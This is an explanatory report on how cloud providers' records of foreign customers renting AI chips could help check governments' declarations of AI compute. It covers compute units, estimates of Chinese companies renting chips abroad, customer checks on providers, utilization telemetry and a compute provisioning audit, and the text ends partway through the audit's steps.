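# Cloud Providers' Records of Foreign Customers as a Check on State Declarations of AI Compute

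## What is a state declaration of AI compute, and why would cloud records help check it?

A state declaration of AI compute is a government's formal statement to other governments about how much AI computing power it holds or uses. The idea comes from arms control, where states have long told each other how many warships or missiles they have. It suits AI because the largest AI systems need thousands of specialized, expensive chips, which can be counted. As of December 2026, no treaty requires such a declaration, though researchers who draft possible AI treaties usually start with one.

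A company can train an AI model over the internet on chips it rents in another country, without importing any. A government that counts only the chips on its own soil leaves out this compute. Cloud providers record who rented how many chips and for how long, and those records might serve as a check on what governments declare.

### Chips, clouds and units

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does the enormous number of multiplications and additions AI requires, many of them at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own. Developers use accelerators to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and then to run it for users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes large-scale use to mean thousands of AI chips working for several months. That many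 chips need a data center, a building with the power supply, cooling and fast internal network to keep them working.

Many users of accelerators don't own any. They rent them through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a provider rents out servers, storage and networks over the internet. The provider maintains the building and the machines, and the customer can log in from anywhere and run its own software. Any company that rents out computing power is a cloud provider. The few largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips. Resellers buy capacity from a provider and sell it to their own customers.

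A bare number of chips says little, since one new chip can do the work of several old ones. US export controls therefore use a measure of speed called total processing performance (TPP). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, give the formula:

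TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

The 2 is there because each step consists of two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying by the bit length keeps the comparison fair, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so the product is almost the same.

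A data center's aggregate TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs. Dividing that sum by 15,824, the TPP of one H100, gives the number of H100s with the same computing power, called H100-equivalents. Suppose an operator has 1,000 H100s and 2,000 of Nvidia's older A100s, which have a TPP of 4,992 each. The aggregate TPP is 15,824,000 + 9,984,000 = 25,808,000, or about 1,631 H100-equivalents. Simply counting the 3,000 chips would make the site look nearly twice as powerful as it is. Both units leave out memory and the links between chips, which also affect how well a cluster trains a model. Scher and colleagues think these matter less than speed, although their draft sets a separate limit on memory.

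H100-equivalents measure capacity, the amount of compute a state holds on a given day. The amount it uses also depends on how long the chips run. Using 10,000 chips for 90 days comes to 21.6 million chip-hours, as does using 30,000 chips for 30 days. The distinction between capacity and use is easy to overlook when the chips sit in a state's own data centers. But rented chips may have one customer in March and another in April, so a figure for rented compute means little without dates.

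### Where a chip stands, who owns it and who uses it

Suppose a company headquartered in state B rents 10,000 H100s for three months to train a model. The cloud provider is headquartered in state A and keeps those chips in a data center in state C, where electricity is cheap.

The chips are in C, the host state, and belong to a firm from A, the provider's home state. The company that decides what they compute answers to B, the customer state. If that company had signed the contract through a subsidiary in a fourth country, B would still be the customer state, provided the customer is traced to its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain.

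Each of the three governments has a different kind of control over the chips. State C can send inspectors into the building or cut off its power. State A can use its own law to order the provider to hand over information or drop the customer. State B can regulate what the company trains.

If all three governments declare their AI compute under an agreed rule that counts chips by location, only C reports the 10,000 chips. If the rule is based on ownership, A reports them, and if it is based on use, B does. With no agreed rule, the same chips could be counted three times or not at all, and each government could truthfully say it had followed its own definition.

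For an agreement meant to restrain AI development, the use of compute matters most. Suppose state B has 50,000 H100s at home and has accepted some limit on what it does with its compute. Inspectors visit its data centers and find exactly 50,000, but for three months its companies also use 10,000 H100s rented from a cloud provider in state C. The inspectors had no reason to visit that provider, and inspectors in state C could count every server there without learning who was using it.

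The declaration should still include the other two counts. In a crisis, A or C could cut off B's company from its rented chips within hours, but neither could do that with the 50,000 chips in B. Adding rented and domestic chips into one total would hide this difference, so it would be better to list them separately.

### What a state would declare, and why it might

The simplest declaration is a list of large data centers, with the location, the owner, and the number and type of chips at each. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would require each party to register its chip clusters within 120 days. As precedents, they cite the naval treaties between the world wars and START I, the 1991 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data on their nuclear missiles and bombers. Their rules cover clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, an aggregate TPP of 253,184; sixteen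 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They set the threshold this low because they want to stop almost all training of advanced models. States that only wanted to estimate each other's capacity could set it at thousands of chips and would have much less to report.

A register of clusters counts them by location. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) contains a proposal that goes a little further, in which allied states would share limited, aggregated information about the data centers in their jurisdiction and the cloud computing jobs there. This information would still come only from the host state. To cover use, a declaration would also need the customer state to report how much compute its companies rent abroad, in which countries and over what period. Other states would find this the hardest part of the declaration to check by observation.

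A government would declare its AI compute mostly to get other governments to do the same. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust their rivals to do likewise, since a state that held back alone could be at a disadvantage. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point in September 2026, warning that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses in AI development would not address the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A declaration gives verification a starting point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a process in which a state reports its chips, inspectors confirm the report, and cameras or features on the chips then make sure that the chips stay where they are.

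Compute is also better suited to declaration than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are physical objects from a supply chain with few companies, whereas an improved training method can fit in an email. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, repeats an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

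There are also serious arguments against declaring. An honest figure would reveal to rivals how strong or weak a state is, and Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. A state that intends to cheat will declare too little. A declaration is therefore only about as useful as the means of checking it. Researchers have proposed enough of these that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) offers a taxonomy.

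No treaty in force in December 2026 obliges a state to declare its AI compute. The most prominent recent initiative came on November 23, 2026, when Guterres asked UN member states at a summit in Barbados to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The UN's own account, carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), says the framework should include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, "basic transparency requirements", independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to put all this into practice. Negotiators could perhaps interpret the transparency item to include compute, but the list does not mention it, and Guterres called only for states to begin discussions.

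Other talks are no closer to requiring states to declare their AI compute. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, was not meant to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). At their November summit in Shenzhen, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. That same month, the United States and nine partners, not including China, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions,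 according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the far stricter treaty they propose does not yet exist.

### Two reports of one transaction

If states did start to declare their AI compute, mirror reporting could help check the declarations. In this old method, both parties to a transaction report it separately and someone compares the reports. In international trade, the standard example, the exporting country records a shipment as it leaves and the importing country records it as it arrives. *UK trade in goods statistics* calls the partner country's figure the "mirror flow", which in theory should match the UK's own figure.

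In practice, two countries' figures for the same trade often differ. Harvard Growth Lab's *When Numbers Diverge* gives an example from 2023 in which the exporter reported $603 million and the importer reported $1.1 billion, 82% more. Statisticians call such gaps asymmetries, and most of the explanations are innocent. Importers commonly include freight and insurance in the value, while exporters leave them out. Goods also travel through third countries, which OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026) treats as the largest source of distortion in merchandise trade statistics. A gap between two mirror reports is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it proves nothing by itself. The method is still useful because a government that wants to falsify its figure has to worry about a second figure it does not control.

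Checking a state's declaration against trade records works fairly well for chips that are shipped. An accelerator that goes from a factory in one country to a data center in another leaves an export record, an import record and the seller's invoice. If state C declares 20,000 accelerators but its suppliers' records add up to 50,000, C needs to explain the difference. It may have resold chips to a neighbor or scrapped old ones, or it may be hiding a data center.

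The method fails for rented chips because they do not move. When the company from state B starts using the 10,000 H100s it rents, the servers stay in state C under the same owner. Nothing crosses a border, so neither B nor C has a customs record of the deal. The only customs records are from when the chips first arrived in C, perhaps a year earlier, and they do not include B's company.

Trade statisticians leave out many hired machines even when they cross a border. Under *Reasons for trade in goods asymmetries*, another piece of British guidance, trade figures should exclude goods that cross a border on hire or on an operating lease of less than two years. B's company does send money across the border when it pays its bill, and statisticians may record the payment as trade in services. But they would record only a sum in dollars under a broad heading such as computer services. The sum could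 be for accelerators, email accounts or data storage, so nobody could use it to work out the number of chips.

The cloud provider does keep records of a rental, though, because it has to assign particular machines to the customer and charge for the time. These records show which customer rented how many chips, where and for how long, so they could take the place of the missing customs form. State B would declare how much compute its companies rent abroad, and providers would report how much they rent to those companies. If B declared 4,000 H100-equivalents for a quarter and the providers' records added up to 10,000, the other states would know the size of the gap and which data centers to ask about first.

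This check helps with one part of verification as Baker and colleagues describe it, accounting for the use of *known* data centers. It does not help find hidden ones. It is also more lopsided than the check used in trade, where two governments each collect their own figures, because one of the two reports here comes from a private company. Other states will see that report only if the company's home state (A in the example) compels or allows its disclosure, and A may well be B's chief rival.

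## How much AI compute is rented across borders, and by whom?

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese companies probably had access to between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents outside China in early 2026. The median estimate, about 1,026,000, is higher than the article's figure for all the AI chips that Chinese firms have made themselves (904,000). If the median is right, a Chinese declaration that covered only chips in China would miss more than a third of the article's total for the country, 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

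Most research on cross-border rental is about China because of US export controls. The controls bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but until November 2026 those companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries. An investor quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) said the chips could be in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

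### Where the estimates come from

ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation. It gave each overseas project that Chinese companies seem to use a range of possible sizes, then repeatedly picked a random size from each range and added up the sizes. Half of the totals were above 1,026,000. Some ranges are narrow because the number of chips is public. The most uncertain project is a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, which involves the US cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

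The simulation also multiplies its total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is a guess, and raising it from 1.2 to 1.5, for example, would add 25% to the result. Results like these can also change quickly. In the same article, the median from a simulation of chips smuggled into China in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of a single smuggling case.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated an upper and a lower bound on how much Chinese companies rent. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main chip designers sold from 2022 through 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that cloud providers set aside for leading US AI developers left 11 million, and sorting through the smaller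 buyers reduced the figure to about 9 million. Chinese companies could be using that much only if nobody else rented any of it. The lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is based on rentals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to this, if the reports are accurate.

The two estimates are similar, but they rely on many of the same news reports, so the agreement is weak evidence. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. It also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, although its author admits that the two articles could contain errors that cancel out. This comparison also checks only the total, which would be the same if smugglers had brought in 300,000 more H100-equivalents than ChinaTalk assumed and companies had rented 300,000 fewer.

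Some of ChinaTalk's million may not be rented, since the simulation includes clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves abroad. If a Chinese company owns the chips in such a cluster, no foreign provider has a rental record for them.

Latency, the delay when data travels long distances, is a weaker obstacle to Chinese companies using this compute for large-scale training than ChinaTalk suggests, because most of the traffic during training is between chips in the same building. The customer can deliver the training data once and collect the finished model at the end. According to Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 60 hard drives of data, for use on about 300 servers their employer had rented there. A more important limit is that the million H100-equivalents are spread over many sites and customers, so no single company could use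 them all for one model.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, supplied much of the data behind these estimates but has not measured cross-border rental. Its figures for who owns AI chips leave out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and its figures for who uses them cover only five developers, all American. For scale, Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so all Chinese companies together may have had about 60% as much compute abroad as OpenAI had in total.

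These estimates predate the US rule of November 2026, which requires a license for large rentals to Chinese companies. By early December, the research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), so the amount of rented compute may already be falling.

### The known rentals

The rental with the most public detail is fairly small. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The chips were Blackwells, the generation after the H100 (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*). They belong to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Indonesia's second-largest mobile phone company, which was formed in 2022 when Indosat Ooredoo, part of a Qatari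 group, merged with Hutchison's Asian telecom business (Fortune, 2026).

Indosat bought 32 server racks from the supplier Aivres for about $100 million, according to 3DTested. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304. Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought the racks. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, and representatives of the university reportedly took part in the negotiations. So at least Aivres and Indosat knew who would use the chips before the sale went through.

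A Blackwell B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so INF Tech's chips come to roughly 5,800 H100-equivalents. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, considers this enough to adapt an existing frontier model but far too little to train a new one. Tan also describes a larger deal from December 2025, in which the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100-equivalents. Together, the two deals make up only about 4% of ChinaTalk's median estimate.

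ByteDance probably accounts for much more. Besides the Johor cluster with Oracle, it has access to B200s through a cloud company in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance* summarizes. ChinaTalk names the company as Aolani Cloud. Nvidia told Wccftech that export rules allow such clouds "by design" and that it vets all its cloud partners before they receive its products, but it did not mention any checks on the partners' own customers.

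ByteDance has also used Nvidia chips inside the United States, Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* for The Information. US export controls did not stop Chinese companies from buying or renting chips that stayed in the United States. Tan suspects that Chinese companies still prefer to rent elsewhere, because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. If so, they tend to avoid the data centers whose records the US government could most easily get.

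Much less is public about Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centers, citing two people with direct knowledge, according to Awesome Capital's *Chinese tech firms said to train AI models abroad* (2025). Accounts of the story differ on which chips the companies used. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, whereas Tom's Hardware refers to the H100 and A100 class. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing power, so 10,000 chips could equal about 1,500 H100s or 10,000, depending on whether they are H20s or H100s.

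American hyperscalers have looked for Chinese customers too. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft offered to rent Nvidia chips outside China to Chinese firms, including AI startups. The article's main finding is about offers and does not establish how many chips Chinese customers rented. Some confirmed purchases were small. According to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*, Shenzhen University spent about $28,000, through an intermediary called Yunda Technology, on an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s. A declaration that counted chips in the thousands could leave out a purchase of that size.

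The most disputed case involves Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. In July 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had trained a model on a cluster of Nvidia GB300s in Thailand (Caijing, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*). By November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for capacity from European neoclouds (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It mainly wanted chips to run its models but also asked about training clusters (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*). Huxiu reports that Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease in Indonesia around the time of the new US rule.

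### Host countries and owners

Huxiu reports that Chinese companies can access about a million H100-equivalents of compute abroad, a total that may come from ChinaTalk, and that about three quarters of it is in Southeast Asia. Malaysia seems to host the most. In the Malaysian state of Johor, computing equipment's power draw grew from 10 megawatts in 2021 to 900 in 2025. Customers there had contracted for more than 2,300 megawatts when Caijing published its article, up from less than 400 at the end of 2023. The Johor figures cover all kinds of data centers, so they can't be converted directly into numbers of AI chips.

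Sales figures based on billing addresses are a poor guide to where AI chips are. Caijing notes that customers billed in Singapore account for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but more than 99% of the equipment they buy goes elsewhere.

The owners are a mixture of American companies, local telecom firms and neoclouds:

| Customer | Host state | Provider | Provider's home state | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
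| INF Tech | Indonesia | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison | Indonesia | 3DTested |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | Oracle | United States | ChinaTalk |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | Aolani Cloud | Not stated | ChinaTalk |
| Tencent | Not stated | A Japanese cloud provider | Japan | Tan |
| Shenzhen University | Not stated | Amazon, through Yunda Technology | United States | 3DTested |
| Moonshot (alleged) | Thailand | Not stated | Not stated | Caijing |

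Because Oracle is subject to US law, the US government could order it to report what ByteDance rents in Johor. The US government has no such direct power over Indosat, so it would have to ask Indonesia or attach conditions to the sale of the chips. If only American providers reported, other states might learn about the largest Chinese rental abroad but not about INF Tech's and Tencent's.

Nobody has published how Chinese rentals divide between American and other providers. The Oracle cluster alone could determine which group has the larger share, and ChinaTalk considers neoclouds the least understood part of the market. American companies are also building more in Southeast Asia. Tan puts US hyperscalers' investment in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion, and expects Chinese customers to use much of the region's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. Contracts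 that long would make providers' records easier to compare with a state's declaration, since the same customer would keep the same chips for many quarters.

Nvidia may also have useful records. In November 2026 it reportedly began requiring that at least 51% of its cloud partners' business be non-Chinese (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). This quota would be hard to enforce without knowing how much each partner rents to Chinese customers. Later that month, some sellers of Nvidia chips reportedly went further and refused to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

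### Customers outside China

Companies in Europe, the Gulf and elsewhere also rent AI chips from foreign providers. By King's count, cloud providers headquartered in the United States have about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. A company in another country that needs thousands of chips will therefore often rent them from an American provider.

Renting from a foreign cloud provider doesn't always mean using chips abroad. If a German company rents chips in Frankfurt from Microsoft, Germany is both the host state and the customer state, and a German count of chips by location would include them. The count would not include chips the same company rents in Virginia. The invoice could look much the same in both cases, so a rental record needs to include the chips' location as well as the customer's name.

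Rental from Gulf companies is growing too. In August 2026 Qatar's Ooredoo, with Nvidia and Nokia, announced a multibillion-dollar AI computing platform called Zankore. Fortune reports that it is aimed at Southeast Asia. If an Indonesian company rented from it, a Qatari provider would hold the rental record.

The amount of compute that other foreign customers rent is even less certain than the amount that Chinese companies rent. King estimates that there are 9 million H100-equivalents of rentable compute. Subtracting the million or so that Chinese companies may use leaves about 8 million for everyone else, but that includes American companies renting at home, and the estimate does not break customers down by country. A verification system that applied to all states would also have to cover these other foreign customers, including those from countries that the US government considers friendly.

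### Found by journalists

Journalists uncovered nearly all of these rentals. The Wall Street Journal found INF Tech's rental, the Financial Times reported on Alibaba's training abroad, and The Information revealed the offers by Google and Microsoft. The main exception is the claim about Moonshot in Thailand, which a White House official made in a social media post. None of the cases came from an official register of rentals.

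The known cases of cross-border rental are a poor sample because reporters hear about a rental when someone involved talks or a document becomes public, and they have looked hardest at Chinese companies in Southeast Asia. A contract between two discreet companies elsewhere could be just as large and never appear in the press. News stories also tend to leave out when a rental started and ended, so readers can't work out how many chip-hours a customer used. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), for example, cites three unnamed people who described Chinese companies trying to rent more chips abroad in November. This is good evidence of demand but not of how many chips the companies got.

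The US government also came to the subject late. News emerged only in August 2026 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, was mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). King was not aware of any cloud provider that shared its total for Chinese customers with the government.

Other states could not detect even a very wrong declaration from public information alone. Suppose China declared that its companies rent 700,000 H100-equivalents abroad. That figure would fit both ChinaTalk's range and King's, but so would 1.7 million, and an analyst would have no good reason to reject either. The providers could narrow the range considerably by adding up their own contracts. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what percentage of their compute serves companies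 headquartered in China, and none would say.

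## What does a cloud provider know about its customers' use of AI chips?

A cloud provider knows how many AI chips each customer rents, where the chips are and how long the customer has them, because it charges for them. It is less sure who ultimately owns the customer, and that ownership determines which state should declare the rental. It normally doesn't know what the customer computes on the chips.

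### Where the idea comes from

Two papers did much to develop the idea of using these commercial records in policy. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to check the identity of their largest AI customers, as banks do under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. They wanted the government to see what Chinese companies were renting through the cloud, but they opposed a complete ban on such rentals because a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled. They suggested starting with customers who used as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, then one of the leading models, so that the checks would affect only a handful of projects.

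*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for providers, who would protect AI models from theft, keep records, check customers' claims about their work, and cut off those who break the rules. To find out what providers already record, the researchers read the privacy policies of six, including Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and interviewed commercial providers.

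Both papers are mainly about government oversight of companies. Checking another government's declaration goes further, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge they did not explore the international side in detail.

### Who the customer is

When a customer opens an account, the provider records a name, a billing address and payment details. At each login, it also records the IP address, time and device. Beyond billing, the provider uses much of this information to detect fraud or sell more services. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of it. Even a genuine billing address may belong to a subsidiary in a country where the parent company does little business.

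A provider can send a bill without knowing who owns the customer. Egan and Heim would therefore require the provider to ask for proof of incorporation, a tax number, and the names of directors and board members. The provider would also record the nationality and identity number of each beneficial owner, meaning a person who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. Egan and Heim expect customers to have this information ready because banks already ask for it.

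For a state declaration, where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered matters more than a person's nationality. INF Tech's founder is an American citizen, so a record of nationality alone would point to the United States instead of China. The enhanced checks on high-risk chip buyers in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) come closer to what a declaration needs because they also cover parent companies, subsidiaries and the size of each shareholding.

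Few customers rent thousands of chips, so a provider could investigate each of them. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on risky clients, and Heim and colleagues think cloud providers may have to do the same when a well-funded customer is hiding its identity. Even so, a shell company can falsify its ownership more easily than anything else in the provider's records.

### How many chips, where and for how long

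Records of the number of chips, their type and the hours of use are much more reliable, because providers need all three for billing. They charge for some machines by the second or hour and for reserved ones by the day or month. Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter these records. Both sides also have money at stake, since a customer would dispute a bill for chips it never received and a provider would not want to give chips away. Location records are just as reliable, because the provider has to know which building each machine is in.

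*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips and gave cloud billing records the highest of four feasibility grades, "currently deployable". The main weakness it identifies is that the records are incomplete, because each provider's records cover only its own customers and none cover the chips that a company runs in its own building.

These records are hard for a customer to falsify, but the provider could change them before passing them on. Heim and colleagues see an unusually strong incentive to do this when the provider and the AI developer are the same firm or close partners. In that case there may not be a normal bill, because a company can treat the use of its own chips as an internal matter.

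### How hard the chips worked

A provider can charge for an idle chip, so its bills don't show how much work the chip did. To find that out, it has to monitor utilization, which can mean either the share of time a chip is busy or the share of its peak arithmetic speed that it achieves. The two can differ widely. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that a chip waiting for data from its memory can look busy while it does little arithmetic. Only the share of peak speed is useful for working out how much a customer computed.

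A provider can estimate this share from counters on Nvidia's chips. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) does so by multiplying the share of clock cycles in which a chip's matrix units are active by the chip's clock speed as a share of its maximum. If the units are active in 40% of cycles and the clock runs at 90% of its maximum, utilization is 36%. The method requires no access to the customer's code. It also revealed an error in one training job on 288 chips, where the job's own software reported 54% utilization but the counters showed about 26%. A provider relying on the software would have overestimated the amount of computation by a factor of about two.

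Providers don't need such readings for billing, and some don't collect them. The readings may also be hard to compare across a fleet with different kinds of chips. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) found that detailed counters were not consistently available across the generations of chips in one academic cluster.

Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a data center, sometimes for billing, and monitor traffic between servers to keep the system running properly. The traffic between servers can reveal which ones worked on the same job, which matters because 10,000 chips working together can train a much larger model than 10,000 chips working separately. A customer could disguise the traffic pattern, though Heim and colleagues expect that this would slow its work.

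Power consumption is easy to measure but hard to convert into an estimate of computation. A chip draws much more power when it is working than when it is idle, but the increase is not proportional to the number of operations. Some chips also keep drawing power while idle in the middle of a job. Baker and colleagues list a related open research problem, which is to predict how efficiently a given job could run on a given cluster and how much power it would then draw.

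### What the provider does not see

Providers do not normally look at a customer's code, data or AI model. According to Heim and colleagues, they do so only with the customer's permission, to keep the cluster running, or when the law requires it. Some chips, including the H100, support confidential computing, which prevents even the provider from reading a customer's work. A provider can ask what the chips are for, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that the answer would be hard to verify.

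From the outside, a provider can still make a good guess about whether a customer is training a model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using nine basic readings that Nvidia chips give every second, such as temperature, power and memory use. Accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads, which the researchers had disguised and which were new to the software. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97% accuracy with an electrical probe, which doesn't depend on readings that the operator could fake.

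These results may not carry over to a large data center, because Rahman and Tajdari's biggest test machines had eight chips and a rental large enough to interest other governments would have thousands. False alarms are another concern. Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each false alarm led to a report to a regulator.

A declaration of how much compute a state's companies rent does not require information about how they use the chips, but an agreement that limited training would, because a company can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer users' questions with an old one.

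### From chips to operations

Regulators often measure AI training by the total number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can estimate a customer's total with a simple formula, which Avellar and Grunewald adapt from Heim and colleagues:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

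Take again the company from state B, with its 10,000 rented H100s, and let it use them for 90 days. This is a realistic size: Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of training on about 10,500 newer Nvidia chips. With the H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 100% utilization and 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, the result is:

989 × 10¹² × 1 × 7,776,000 × 10,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations

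No real customer gets close to 100%. Pedersen and colleagues describe 35–50% as healthy for training but found an average of only about 20% on a group of Nvidia's own clusters. Reflection AI gives an average of 18% for its model, with 7.7% in one of the later stages. The answer changes in proportion:

| Utilization | Where the figure comes from | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Theoretical maximum | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |
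| 50% | Top of the healthy range (Pedersen and colleagues) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 35% | Bottom of the healthy range (Pedersen and colleagues) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 20% | Average on Nvidia's clusters (Pedersen and colleagues) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 7.7% | A later training stage (Reflection AI) | 0.6 × 10²⁵ |

The bill would be the same in every row, but the estimate at 50% utilization is more than six times the estimate at 7.7%, and the total passes the EU threshold only if utilization is above 13%. Some chips do even less work. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of 319 chips at a university, found that half of the jobs kept the chips' processing units less than 5% busy on average. A company that pays by the hour has more reason to avoid such waste.

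The theoretical maximum also depends on how many bits the chips use for each number. With 8-bit numbers, the maximum in the example would double to about 1.5 × 10²⁶. Nvidia's counter method gives a percentage of the peak regardless of the number format, so a provider would still have to find out which peak applies.

Careful researchers can get different answers from similar inputs. Heim and colleagues write that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. With the peak speed used above, the formula gives about 38,000 H100s. Governments that wanted to compare totals would first have to agree on a peak speed for each type of chip.

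PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European Commission lets AI developers estimate training compute from either their chip use or the model's design. A developer could do both and compare the results, but a cloud provider doesn't know the model's design, so it can only make the estimate from chip use.

A declaration of rented compute would therefore work better in H100-equivalents and chip-hours than in operations. State B and the provider can both report 10,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days without assuming anything about utilization. If they reported operations, their figures could differ by a factor of two or more even if neither cheated.

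Capacity overstates how much computing a customer has done. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) refers to research on "ghost occupancy", in which chips are assigned to a job but produce nothing useful. The overstated figure is still of some use to other governments, because a company could start using its idle chips the next day.

### Auditing what providers rent out

Avellar and Grunewald turn the accounting into a procedure called a compute provisioning audit. They designed it for US export controls, in case BIS limits how much compute foreign cloud providers may sell to certain customers. The provider carries out all four steps:

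1. It collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer, along with readings of utilization or power if it has them.
2. It applies the formula to each customer. If it can't measure utilization, it uses a standard assumption or makes an estimate from power consumption.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the result against the total hours billed.
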